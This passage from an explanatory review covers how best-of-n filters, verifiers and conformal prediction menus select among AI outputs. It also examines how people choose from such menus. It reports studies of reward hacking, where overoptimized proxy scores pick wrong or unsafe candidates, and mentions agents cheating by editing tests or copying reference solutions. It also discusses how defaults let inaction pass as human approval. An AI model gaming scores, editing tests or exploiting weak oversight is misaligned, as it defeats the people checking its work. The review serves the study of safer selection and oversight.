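The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. The scoring bug above makes true value rise, fall and rise again, and capping the values to make them bounded would not remove either turning point. The conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score goes up, for example if a higher score means a better answer except at the very top of the range, where it means a worse one. Many real scores may meet this condition, but it needs checking. A developer who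 sees accuracy rising or falling can't be certain that the trend won't later reverse.

### Is best-of-n a bad method or a badly tuned one?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n against earlier work that found it inferior to more complicated methods. The earlier work assumed that the proxy score was numerically close to true value, and judged methods by the average true value they achieved. Sriraman and Block argue that people usually only say which of two answers is better, so a numerical true value may not exist. They instead judge a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output beats a reference answer on true quality, and measure the proxy's error by how often it misranks two typical answers. By these standards, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, but it still goes wrong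 when n is too large.

The choice of n matters so much because a proxy can rank most pairs of answers correctly and still give the worst answers the highest scores. Suppose a proxy ranks answers correctly, except that the 1% it scores highest are in fact the worst. It still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, since few pairs include one of those answers. Best-of-10 picks one of them about 10% of the time, and best-of-500 does so more than 99% of the time.

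Win rate is a reasonable measure for chatbot answers, but it counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one. If a filter picks a slightly better invoice fix nine times out of ten, and the tenth time picks one that deletes the customer records, its win rate is 90%. Average value or the rate of serious failures would often be a better guide for deciding what to let onto a menu.

How large n can safely be also depends on how much data went into the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

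√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy score and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is the smaller, the filter is searching less than its score would support. If ln M is the smaller, further search gains nothing and may do harm. Since K is close to ln n − 1, the useful number of candidates should grow as some power of the number of comparisons.

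They tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For their smallest filter, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Collecting more preferences does improve a filter, but making a very hard search safe this way would take a very large number of them.

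### Tests that pass wrong answers

Many filters, such as software tests and AI judges, accept or reject candidates instead of ranking them. The literature calls such checks verifiers. If the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that the pick is correct:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s is the probability that a candidate passes, and a is the probability that it passes and is also correct. The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing candidates that are correct, and drawing more candidates doesn't change it. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which soon approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

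Suppose the tests pass 90% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones. For a routine bug, where 30% of the model's fixes are correct, 79% of those that pass are correct. For a hard bug, where only 2% are correct, that share falls to 16% because there are so many more wrong fixes to let through. With 64 attempts at the hard bug, there is a 73% chance that the pool contains a correct fix, but a single automatic pick from those that pass is correct only 16% of the time. A menu of three passing fixes chosen at random would include a correct one about 40% of the time, so it would still have no correct fix in almost half of the cases where the pool contains one.

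Real systems show similar gaps. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted competition mathematics problems many times, at least one attempt was correct for 98% of problems, but a majority vote over the attempts was correct for about 43%. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 10,000 samples per problem and found that correct solutions were rare for many problems.

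Asking more judges may not help either. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another mathematics test, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Iyengar found that a majority vote among judges made the filter worse on MATH-500 by increasing the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this did not happen on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer that passes the filter does harm. They filtered solutions to coding problems with a limited set of tests and judged correctness with a much larger hidden set. Each correct program earned one point, and each wrong program that passed lost up to eight. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for weak models when mistakes were heavily penalized.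 Easy problems get a passing solution within the first few attempts, so later attempts mostly affect hard problems, where passing solutions are much more likely to be wrong.

Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the limited tests but failed the full ones, so some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had. The argument depends on the tests, so it doesn't matter that the models are old. It doesn't apply when the verifier accepts no wrong answers, as with computer-checked mathematical proofs, because a larger search is better in those cases.

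### Unsafe candidates that look safe

The same problem affects safety checks. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, using simulated robots that had to move objects without, for example, touching a human hand. At each step, the robot's model proposed up to 75 movements, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, for instance by misplacing objects by about ten centimeters.

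Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still helped a little. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, violations fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed most of the safety benefit but a smaller share of the benefit to completion. Results on some tasks got much worse. In a banana-placing task, which the researchers selected because it showed this effect, violations rose from four in ten attempts to eight in ten as the number of candidates increased from five to 50.

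The study also tested a rule that first removed every movement predicted to be unsafe. With misplaced objects, the robot still chose an unsafe movement in more decisions as the pool grew, from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more dangerous movements that score well and are predicted to be safe, and the filter can't remove them because it relies on those same predictions.

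A larger pool doesn't always lead to this. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents for which a second model picked the next action from several candidates at each turn. It checked whether the second model favored cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. An AI judge found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and selection did not significantly increase it. This is reassuring about blatant cheating in those tasks, but the verifier results above are mostly about wrong programs that pass weak tests without cheating, which the judge would not have counted.

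*Embedded Agency* (2019) offers a partial explanation for why the findings differ so much. It distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect and suggests that they tend to appear in order as selection gets stronger. The first is ordinary noise in the score. In the second, the score and the value are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other. In the third, candidates are so extreme that the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. In the fourth, another agent designs candidates to exploit the score. Selecting from a handful of candidates per turn may be too weak to produce more than the first effect.

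### Searching less, or less greedily

Drawing fewer candidates avoids the worst of the fall in true scores if the hacking threshold is known. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune calculates this threshold, the number of candidates at which adding more stops helping, from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Iyengar's SPLIT uses a small set of labelled tasks to choose the number of candidates, the models and the amount of checking. In tests it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test.

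Both methods need someone to supply the true answers. If the people who label the sample can't see a flaw, the calculation will recommend too large an n. Generating fewer candidates also lowers the chance that at least one is correct. For the hard bug, cutting the attempts from 64 to ten reduces that chance from 73% to 18%.

*Soft best-of-n* keeps the large pool but doesn't always take the top candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as a random draw in which each candidate's chance is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is called the temperature. With T = 1 and three candidates that score 3, 2 and 0, the chances are about 71%, 26% and 4%. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when T is very high, all candidates become almost equally likely.

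Soft selection helps when the overrated candidates sit just above good ones. In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the score differed from true value only for the top 5% of responses, and a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50. The improvement was smaller for the robots. When the simulator exaggerated how strongly the arm responded, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With misplaced objects, safe completion rose by only about one point, and no temperature was best for every kind of error. If the score is accurate, soft selection wastes some of the search by passing over the best candidate.

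### Distrusting unfamiliar candidates

A score is most likely to be wrong for answers unlike those it was trained on, so a filter can mark such answers down. Yu and colleagues call their version of this pessimistic scoring "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, and the filter subtracts a penalty proportional to the error.

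On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6% and accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. This shrank the drop between the peak and 512 candidates from 7.8 percentage points to 1.5. The strength of the penalty mattered a lot, since a light one left accuracy at 72.5% in a separate comparison.

On the other two sets of problems, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and the reward model combined. On BigBench-Hard, it kept accuracy at 22.1% with 512 candidates, compared with 11.0% for the combination. Picking the most ordinary answer worked better than using the score at all, but this is as much evidence that the reward model was poor on those problems as it is that caution helps.

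Familiar answers aren't always the best ones, and this filter can't easily distinguish an invoice fix that takes an unusual but better approach from one that exploits a flaw in the score. Pessimism therefore makes the menu safer and more conventional, and it may be a poor choice for people who want a menu because they hope to see something they hadn't thought of.

### Choosing at random from the top

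Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, proposed a more drastic limit called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it crashes the market. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, in proportion to how often some trusted source, called the base distribution, would produce them.

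This design is appealing because its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing what is wrong with the score. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm, so if no harm is negative, expected harm is also at most 1/q times what it was. If one output in a million is disastrous, picking from the top 1% makes a disaster no more likely than one in 10,000, and a menu of three such picks contains a disastrous option at most three times in 10,000. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of the rule that also handles ties, which matter when many programs pass the same tests.

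Best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a random pick from the top 1%, because 100 draws can include a disastrous output at most 100 times as often as one draw. But the guarantee for best-of-n weakens as the pool grows, unlike the guarantee for the random pick. With 10,000 candidates and the bug that adds ten points to the score of one candidate in 1,000, best-of-n almost always picks a buggy candidate, while a random pick from the top 1% is buggy 10% of the time. The average true value is 1.1 for best-of-n and about 1.7 for the random pick. Without the bug, best-of-n does better, averaging 2.7 compared with 1.9 for the random pick.

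That loss is the main objection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how hard an AI system optimizes would reduce performance too much to be a good safety measure, because it restricts good plans as well as bad ones. This seems right if the score is known to be sound, but the loss looks more acceptable when nobody has tested the score at the extremes, especially where a single bad pick would do great harm.

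A harder problem is finding a base distribution that can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if a search for the most extreme apple would find the rotten one. But if one apple in 100 is rotten, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% could pick a rotten one every time. A language model's own output is an obvious base distribution, but language models have repeated the same mistakes, so it shouldn't be trusted too far.

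Sriraman and Block's own remedy, a version of best-of-n, is similar. It penalizes any selection rule that makes a response more than a set number of times as likely as it is under the original model. They prove that its win rate doesn't decline as n grows, but someone has to choose the limit, as with q.

### Leaving room for unfiltered samples

A menu can also reserve a place for an unfiltered candidate drawn at random from the generator, which shows what the generator ordinarily produces. Over many menus, these candidates give the designers a fair sample for comparing proxy scores with people's judgements, which is the kind of data HedgeTune needs. A good candidate that the filter would have rejected can appear only in this place.

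A random candidate usually takes the place of a better one. For the hard bug, replacing one of three passing fixes with a random one cuts the menu's coverage from about 40% to 30%. A random candidate may also be unsafe in ways the filter would have caught, so a system might reasonably keep its basic safety checks and drop only the ranking.

Wrongly rejected candidates are also rare in the unfiltered sample. In the routine-bug example, about one unfiltered fix in 33 is correct but would fail the tests. For the hard bug it is one in 500, so designers who rely on this sample would learn about the filter's mistakes mostly from the tasks where those mistakes matter least.

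## When a filter and a person choose better together than alone

A filter that makes mistakes can still be worth having if the chooser tends to make different ones. The filter removes some bad candidates that the chooser might have picked, and the chooser rejects some that the filter let through. Researchers call it *complementarity* when the pair chooses better than either would alone.

A person and an algorithm working together often do no better than one of them alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that each reported results for a person alone, an algorithm alone, and a person with the algorithm's help. The person with help did best in only 16 of them. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which human-AI pairs did worse, on average, than the better partner alone, with the losses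 concentrated in decision tasks.

People who receive a recommendation have to judge when to follow it, and they often judge badly. A filtered menu avoids part of this problem because people can't choose an option that the filter has removed, whether or not they trust the filter.

### Two imperfect rankings

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyzed a simple model of this arrangement. The aim is to pick the best of n options. The filter ranks them all and passes its top k to the chooser, who picks the one highest in their own ranking. The filter decides alone when k is 1, and the chooser decides alone when k equals n.

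Both rankings contain random mistakes. In the main version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φm), where m is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. With φ = 1, each extra wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by about 2.7.

Suppose there are three invoice fixes, A, B and C, from best to worst. The filter ranks them C, A, B and passes its top two to the programmer, who ranks them B, A, C. On their own, the filter would have picked C and the programmer would have picked B. Together they pick A, the best fix, because the filter drops B and the programmer prefers A to C. Donahue and colleagues call this a good event, meaning the pair succeeds where the filter alone would have failed.

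Every good event has a matching bad event, in which the pair fails where the filter alone would have succeeded. Swapping the best option with the filter's first choice in both rankings produces the bad event. In this example, swapping A and C means the filter ranks the fixes A, C, B and the programmer ranks them B, C, A. The filter alone would have picked A, the best fix, but the programmer picks C from a menu of A and C.

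Because the good and bad events match one to one, the pair does better than the filter alone only if good events are more likely than bad ones. The two events above are equally likely, since each contains three wrong pairs in total, so the advantage comes from other cases. For example, if the filter ranks the fixes C, A, B and the programmer ranks them correctly, that good event contains two wrong pairs and the matching bad event contains four. When φ = 1, this makes the good event about seven times as likely.

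Donahue and colleagues proved that the pair always beats either partner alone if the two are equally accurate, their mistakes are independent, and the menu has two options. With three options in total, the formula gives these chances of picking the best one:

| | Filter alone | Chooser alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy (φ = 1) | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Better chooser (φ = 1.3 against 1) | 66.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
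| Better filter (φ = 1.3 against 1) | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

The chooser's accuracy matters more than the filter's. Even the weaker filter includes the best option 91% of the time, so a better filter could include it at most 9 percentage points more often. A better chooser picks the best option more often when the filter has included it.

In the last row, the person lowers the success rate by almost three percentage points. For three options, Donahue and colleagues found that a chooser can benefit from a noticeably worse filter, but a filter benefits from a worse chooser only if the gap is very small. This is awkward for oversight because the model predicts that the human pick will more often make the outcome worse as filters become more accurate than the people they serve.

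In the model, the pair succeeds only if it finds the best option, so picking the second best is as bad as picking the worst. A person who often swaps the best fix for a nearly identical one would therefore score poorly, even if they were valuable in practice because they reliably rejected any fix that deletes customer records.

### When the filter's ranking sways the chooser

These results change if the chooser sees the filter's ranking and is influenced by it. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring by pulling the chooser's ranking towards the filter's order with weight w and towards the correct order with weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

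With full anchoring (w = 1), the pair always does worse than the filter alone, regardless of how accurate either is, on any menu of two or more options. In the three-option example with equal accuracy, the success rate falls from 69.3% to 55.2%. The fully anchored chooser treats the filter's ranking as correct but makes random errors in following it, and so picks the filter's second choice 27% of the time. The second choice is the best option much less often than the first, so these errors lower the success rate overall.

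A real person could avoid this loss by always taking the top option, which would match the filter. The theorem therefore describes someone who adds noise but no knowledge. Partial anchoring seems more realistic, and a little of it is enough to remove the benefit. In the same example, a weight of a quarter lowers the pair's success rate to 66.1%, slightly below the filter's own, and a weight of a half lowers it to 62.4%.

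Anchoring also affects how long the menu should be. In simulations with five options, Donahue and colleagues found that the stronger the anchoring, the shorter the menu had to be for the pair to do better than either partner. With enough anchoring, the best menu had one option, because in the model each extra option gives the person another chance to choose wrongly. But a one-option menu can't serve as oversight, so if that is the menu's purpose, it would be better to weaken the anchoring, perhaps by hiding the filter's order.

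Hiding the order doesn't help if the filter and the chooser rely on the same information. Donahue and colleagues list shared information as another reason for the two rankings to be correlated. If a misleading bug report fools both the filter and the programmer, the programmer will tend to repeat the filter's mistake even without seeing its ranking.

### Menus with guaranteed coverage

A menu of fixed length is too long when the filter is nearly certain and too short when it has little idea. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that varies the length and guarantees a chosen level of coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure, which might work as follows for a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs:

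1. Collect 99 photographs that the model was not trained on and whose correct diagnoses are known.
2. Give each photograph a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. To get 90% coverage, sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, show every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

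If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, the menu has one option. If it gives four diagnoses 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the menu has three.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the menu. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model will produce long menus.

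Coverage sets a ceiling on the accuracy of anyone who has to choose from the menu:

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking the right option when it is there

With 90% coverage, even a perfect chooser is wrong 10% of the time. Higher coverage raises the maximum accuracy but requires longer menus, which are harder to choose from. For example, if coverage is 90% and people pick the right option 88% of the time when it is on the menu, their overall accuracy is 79%. If raising coverage to 99% lengthens the menus so much that people pick the right option only 78% of the time when it is there, their overall accuracy falls to 77%.

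### What happened when people used them

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such menus in a preregistered randomized trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. The three tasks were naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal menu with about the same coverage as the top three. Everyone could give an answer that was not on the menu.

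In all three tasks, people did better with conformal menus than with the top three answers. For the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal menus and 55.4% with the top three. The conformal menus were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and their length showed how certain the model was.

But in two of the three tasks, the model alone did better than the people it was helping. It scored 67.2% on the Reddit comments. People and the model together did better than either alone only in the object task, where people did better than the model even without help.

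The conformal menus helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the benefit came from cases that left people with little to decide. Longer menus tended to appear on examples that people also found hard without help, so people had the most influence over the cases they were worst at. People with menus tended to do worse than people without them on several kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

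A much larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), tested whether people should be allowed to choose answers outside the menu. It collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who chose among 16 labels for distorted photographs. One version of the system accepted only answers from the menu, while the other added an "Other" option that let people give any label. People did better without the "Other" option at every coverage level that was a serious candidate for use.

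De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. People who could leave the menu sometimes found a right answer that wasn't on it, but more often they chose a wrong answer when the right one was on the menu. This is only a partial explanation, because people who have to stay within the menu also pick wrongly from it.

The study is good evidence for discouraging people from leaving the menu in routine tasks where the filter is more accurate than they are. The model was right 84.8% of the time and people alone were right 76.0% of the time, so disagreeing with the model was usually a mistake. Every wrong label also counted equally. Being able to reject every option is a large part of what makes a menu a form of oversight. The study is much weaker evidence against letting a programmer reject three fixes because they would all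 delete customer records.

### A menu at every step

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to a series of choices. They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire on a 10-by-10 map. At each step, an AI agent scored the burning squares, and the player chose one to put out from those whose scores were close enough to the highest. The player therefore had few options when one square scored far above the rest, and more when several had similar high scores.

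At the best setting for how close the scores had to be, players with the agent did 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the agent alone, measured by how many squares caught fire. This is clear complementarity, and it is more impressive because the agent alone played much better than unassisted people.

The gain over the agent is small, though, and may be slightly overstated. The researchers tried 45 settings and reported the best one, which likely benefited from some luck. Several other settings also did better than the agent, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. It is unclear whether the gain would hold outside a simple game.

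### The harm from leaving out the right answer

A menu can raise average accuracy and still lead some people to make mistakes they would have avoided without it. For example, a menu that raises accuracy from 76% to 85% might correct 12 mistakes in every 100 cases and cause three new ones. The people affected by those three may reasonably not be reassured by the higher average.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measured this using the same kind of distorted photographs. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. There was a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and limiting harm to 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate systems.

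They also showed how to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, by having people answer without a menu and counting how often they give a right answer that the menu would have left out. This assumes that shortening a menu never causes someone to miss a right answer that is still on it. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can check it directly, because the same person can't see a case for the first time with both the longer and the shorter menu.

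The menu that makes a person most accurate can leave out the answer most likely to be right. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible labels, which have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert easily tells the second label from the third but often confuses both with the first. With all three labels on the menu, the expert is right 49% of the time. Removing the first label raises this to 60%, because the expert then gets every case right where the second or third label is correct.

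Conformal prediction would never produce that menu, since it adds labels in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues conclude that conformal menus are not optimal, and they propose a method that also accounts for the expert's typical mistakes. Finding the best menu exactly is computationally intractable in general, but their method came close in simulations.

The example also shows a problem with optimizing only for average accuracy. If the labels were diseases, everyone with the most common disease would get the wrong diagnosis, however good the doctor was. To avoid this, a designer could set a minimum coverage for each disease and then look for the most accurate menu that meets those minimums.

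An algorithm can be designed around the chooser's mistakes without removing options. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 simulated hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed to help when people were uncertain, on the assumption that they would follow its advice only then. People who used it made better decisions than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone.

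### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage is not what most decision-makers need. Their objections apply even when the statistics are correct:

- **Coverage is an average over many cases.** A menu could have 99% coverage for the 90% of patients with ordinary skin and 59% for the rest, and its overall coverage would still be 95%. A doctor who reads the 95% as applying to the patient in the room may be badly wrong.
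- **All mistakes count equally.** Leaving melanoma off the menu is much worse than leaving off psoriasis, but both reduce coverage by the same amount.
- **The menu doesn't show which options are more likely.** There is therefore no single best way to choose from it. A very cautious doctor can pick the action with the least bad worst case, but a doctor who wants the best average result needs to know the probabilities.
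- **The chooser may know things that the model doesn't.** A doctor who has talked to the patient has information that the coverage calculation ignored.
- **The population may change.** The guarantee fails if new patients differ from those used to set the threshold.

Showing the probabilities would address the third objection, but it would also reveal the filter's ranking, which could anchor the chooser. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld both the ranking and the probabilities. It is hard to say in general which is better. A chooser with no independent knowledge probably benefits from seeing the probabilities, while one who knows something important that the filter doesn't may do better without them.

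The fourth objection matters most for deciding whether to involve a person at all. Hullman and colleagues say we should expect full automation to give the best decisions if the person has no information the model lacks. If the person does have more information, the model's coverage figure is not the right one for that person. The case for having a person choose is therefore strongest where the filter's guarantee is least informative.

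Newer work tries to connect coverage to decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) responds to the second objection by working out which menus and decision rule go best together when some mistakes are worse than others. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that these methods have had limited practical impact because predictions are almost never the end goal, and that people usually want to control how errors affect a specific decision. Neither approach gives the filter what the doctor learned by talking to the patient.

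### When nobody knows the right answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with a short list of possible answers, one of which is known to be right. A language model writing invoice fixes or business plans has no such list, which causes several problems.

The guarantee can only cover answers that the generator produces. For the hard bug discussed earlier, 64 attempts contain a correct fix 73% of the time, so no threshold can reach 90% coverage, even one that shows the programmer all 64. With photographs, by contrast, a designer can always raise coverage by showing more labels, up to all 16.

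Setting the threshold also requires someone to judge which answers are right. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applies conformal menus to decisions that AI systems make while doing research, such as which direction to pursue. The menus give an advisor a few alternatives to inspect alongside the system's preferred answer. But the benchmark supplies a right answer for every decision, and each type of decision had only 20 to 29 examples for setting its threshold. With so few examples and a 95% coverage target, the standard formula sets each threshold equal to the highest score in its group, so one unusual example can make every menu of that type longer.

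Plans raise a further difficulty because the outcome depends on which one the person picks. A photograph of a dog shows a dog whatever label anyone gives it, but a company that adopts one business plan never learns how the others would have turned out. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) notes that the usual theory assumes a fixed outcome and develops a version for outcomes that depend on the action. This version helps when past records show what followed each kind of action, but a newly written plan may not resemble anything in those records.

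The most serious problem is probably shared mistakes, because a person's choice adds little protection if they miss the same flaws as the filter. Filters for open-ended text often learn from human ratings, so they are likely to miss what people miss, such as a confident explanation of a wrong fix. The photograph studies do not test this well, because image classifiers and people glancing at photographs make rather different mistakes.

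Some features of open-ended tasks make choosing easier. There may be many acceptable fixes, so a menu needs only one, and the programmer can run a fix before accepting it. The programmer may also know how customers use the invoices, which no test checks. People can also ask for changes. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that earlier studies had the person make the final choice from one set of options, and it proposes a method for several rounds of exchange.

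The trials suggest that in open-ended work, a person is likely to improve on the filter when they have relevant knowledge that the filter lacks or can check the options in a different way. If the person just reads the same text and forms an impression, there is little reason to expect the two together to choose better than either would alone.

### Doctors choosing between radiotherapy plans

A study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto shows how experts choose when the choice has real consequences. Radiotherapy for prostate cancer needs a detailed plan for delivering the radiation, and there is usually no single right plan. The researchers trained a model to write these plans and asked doctors to compare them with plans written by human specialists.

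The study covered 100 patients, according to Temerty Medicine's *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology* (2021). Doctors considered 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred the machine's plan to the human one in 72% of comparisons. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, reports that the evaluators were blinded and that the median planning time fell from 118 hours to 47.

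The 72% combines two stages. In the first, doctors judged plans for past patients, and Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* reports that they preferred the machine's plan in over 80% of cases. In the second, the chosen plan would be used to treat a patient. The review says that doctors' choice of machine plans then fell by 21%, which, given the overall figure, suggests they chose them for roughly 60% of these patients.

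It isn't clear whether the doctors' judgment improved or they only became more nervous. The review calls the machine's plans quantitatively superior, which suggests that some of the caution was misplaced, but measurements of a plan may miss things that a doctor notices when responsible for the patient. Either way, the drop is a reason to be careful with the trials described above, in which a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants, because people may choose differently from a menu when their choice affects someone.

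Later research has mostly favored machine planning. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a systematic review, describes a clinical trial of a related treatment in which doctors implant radioactive seeds. The machine's plans were no worse than manual ones by the trial's standard and took less time. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* found that plans produced with one click were clinically feasible and differed from human plans no more than specialists' plans differ from each other.

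UroToday's *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative intent radiation treatment* reports that Alejandro Berlin, one of the Toronto researchers, recommended in a 2022 talk that a feasibility study and a simulation with past patients come before doctors use such a system on patients. He saw no need to repeat the basic technical validation. The Toronto results suggest that even a good simulation may not predict what doctors will choose. These studies mainly compare the machine's plans with human ones, so they do not show whether patients do better when a doctor picks between the two than when the hospital always uses the machine's plan.

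## How the display of options steers the choice

Two menus with the same three options can lead people to different choices, depending on the order of the options, their labels and whether the software preselects one. The number of options can also affect the choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* popularized the subject, call the arrangement of options *choice architecture*. A nudge is a change to the arrangement that favors one option without removing the others. A menu has to appear in some order, so somebody always makes these decisions, even if only by keeping the filter's ranking.

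### Position

Most systems put the highest-scoring option at the top. The effect of the top position alone is hard to measure, because the option there is usually better too. The National Bureau of Economic Research's weekly email of new economics working papers allowed a clean test, because it listed the papers in an effectively random order. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top. Many of these readers were experts choosing what to read in their own field.

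Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, studied hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, which had shuffled the results. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but position didn't affect which of the clicked hotels people booked. This suggests that position mainly determines what people look at, so it should matter less for three short answers than for 50 search results. It could still matter a lot for three long invoice fixes if the programmer stops reading at the first one that seems acceptable.

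Shuffling the options stops the advantage of being listed first from always going to the option the filter ranked highest, though whichever option comes first still benefits. It also hides the filter's ranking, which should reduce the anchoring discussed earlier.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In some European countries, the law registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object, while in others people have to sign up. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that found registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher where donation was the default. However, registration is not the same as donation, and the countries differed in other ways.

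Mertens and colleagues combined many experiments and estimated that defaults have an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If half of people would otherwise pick an option, an effect of this size means roughly three quarters pick it when it is the default. An earlier meta-analysis, which covered only defaults, found an effect of 0.68.

AI products contain defaults that don't look like defaults. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that commercial writing assistants often return a long list of changes followed by a single question about whether to apply them all. The user can accept everything with one click, but to accept only some of the changes, they have to judge and act on each one.

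A finished draft also works like a default, because it stands unless the writer changes it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a language model wrote a paragraph on their behalf. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Many drafts may have needed no changes, since some were based on a paragraph the person had already written. Others were based only on a 0-to-100 rating of how strongly the person agreed, so the model had to make up the reasons. People still edited fewer than 30% of those drafts.

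Defaults are a particular problem for oversight because inaction counts as approval. Suppose the top invoice fix goes into the product at 5 p.m. unless the programmer picks another. The log will look the same whether the programmer read all three fixes and preferred the top one or was in a meeting all afternoon and read none of them.

### Number of options

In the best-known experiment on the number of options, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table of jams in a Californian grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought a jam when the table held six kinds, compared with 3% when it held 24. This effect is usually called choice overload.

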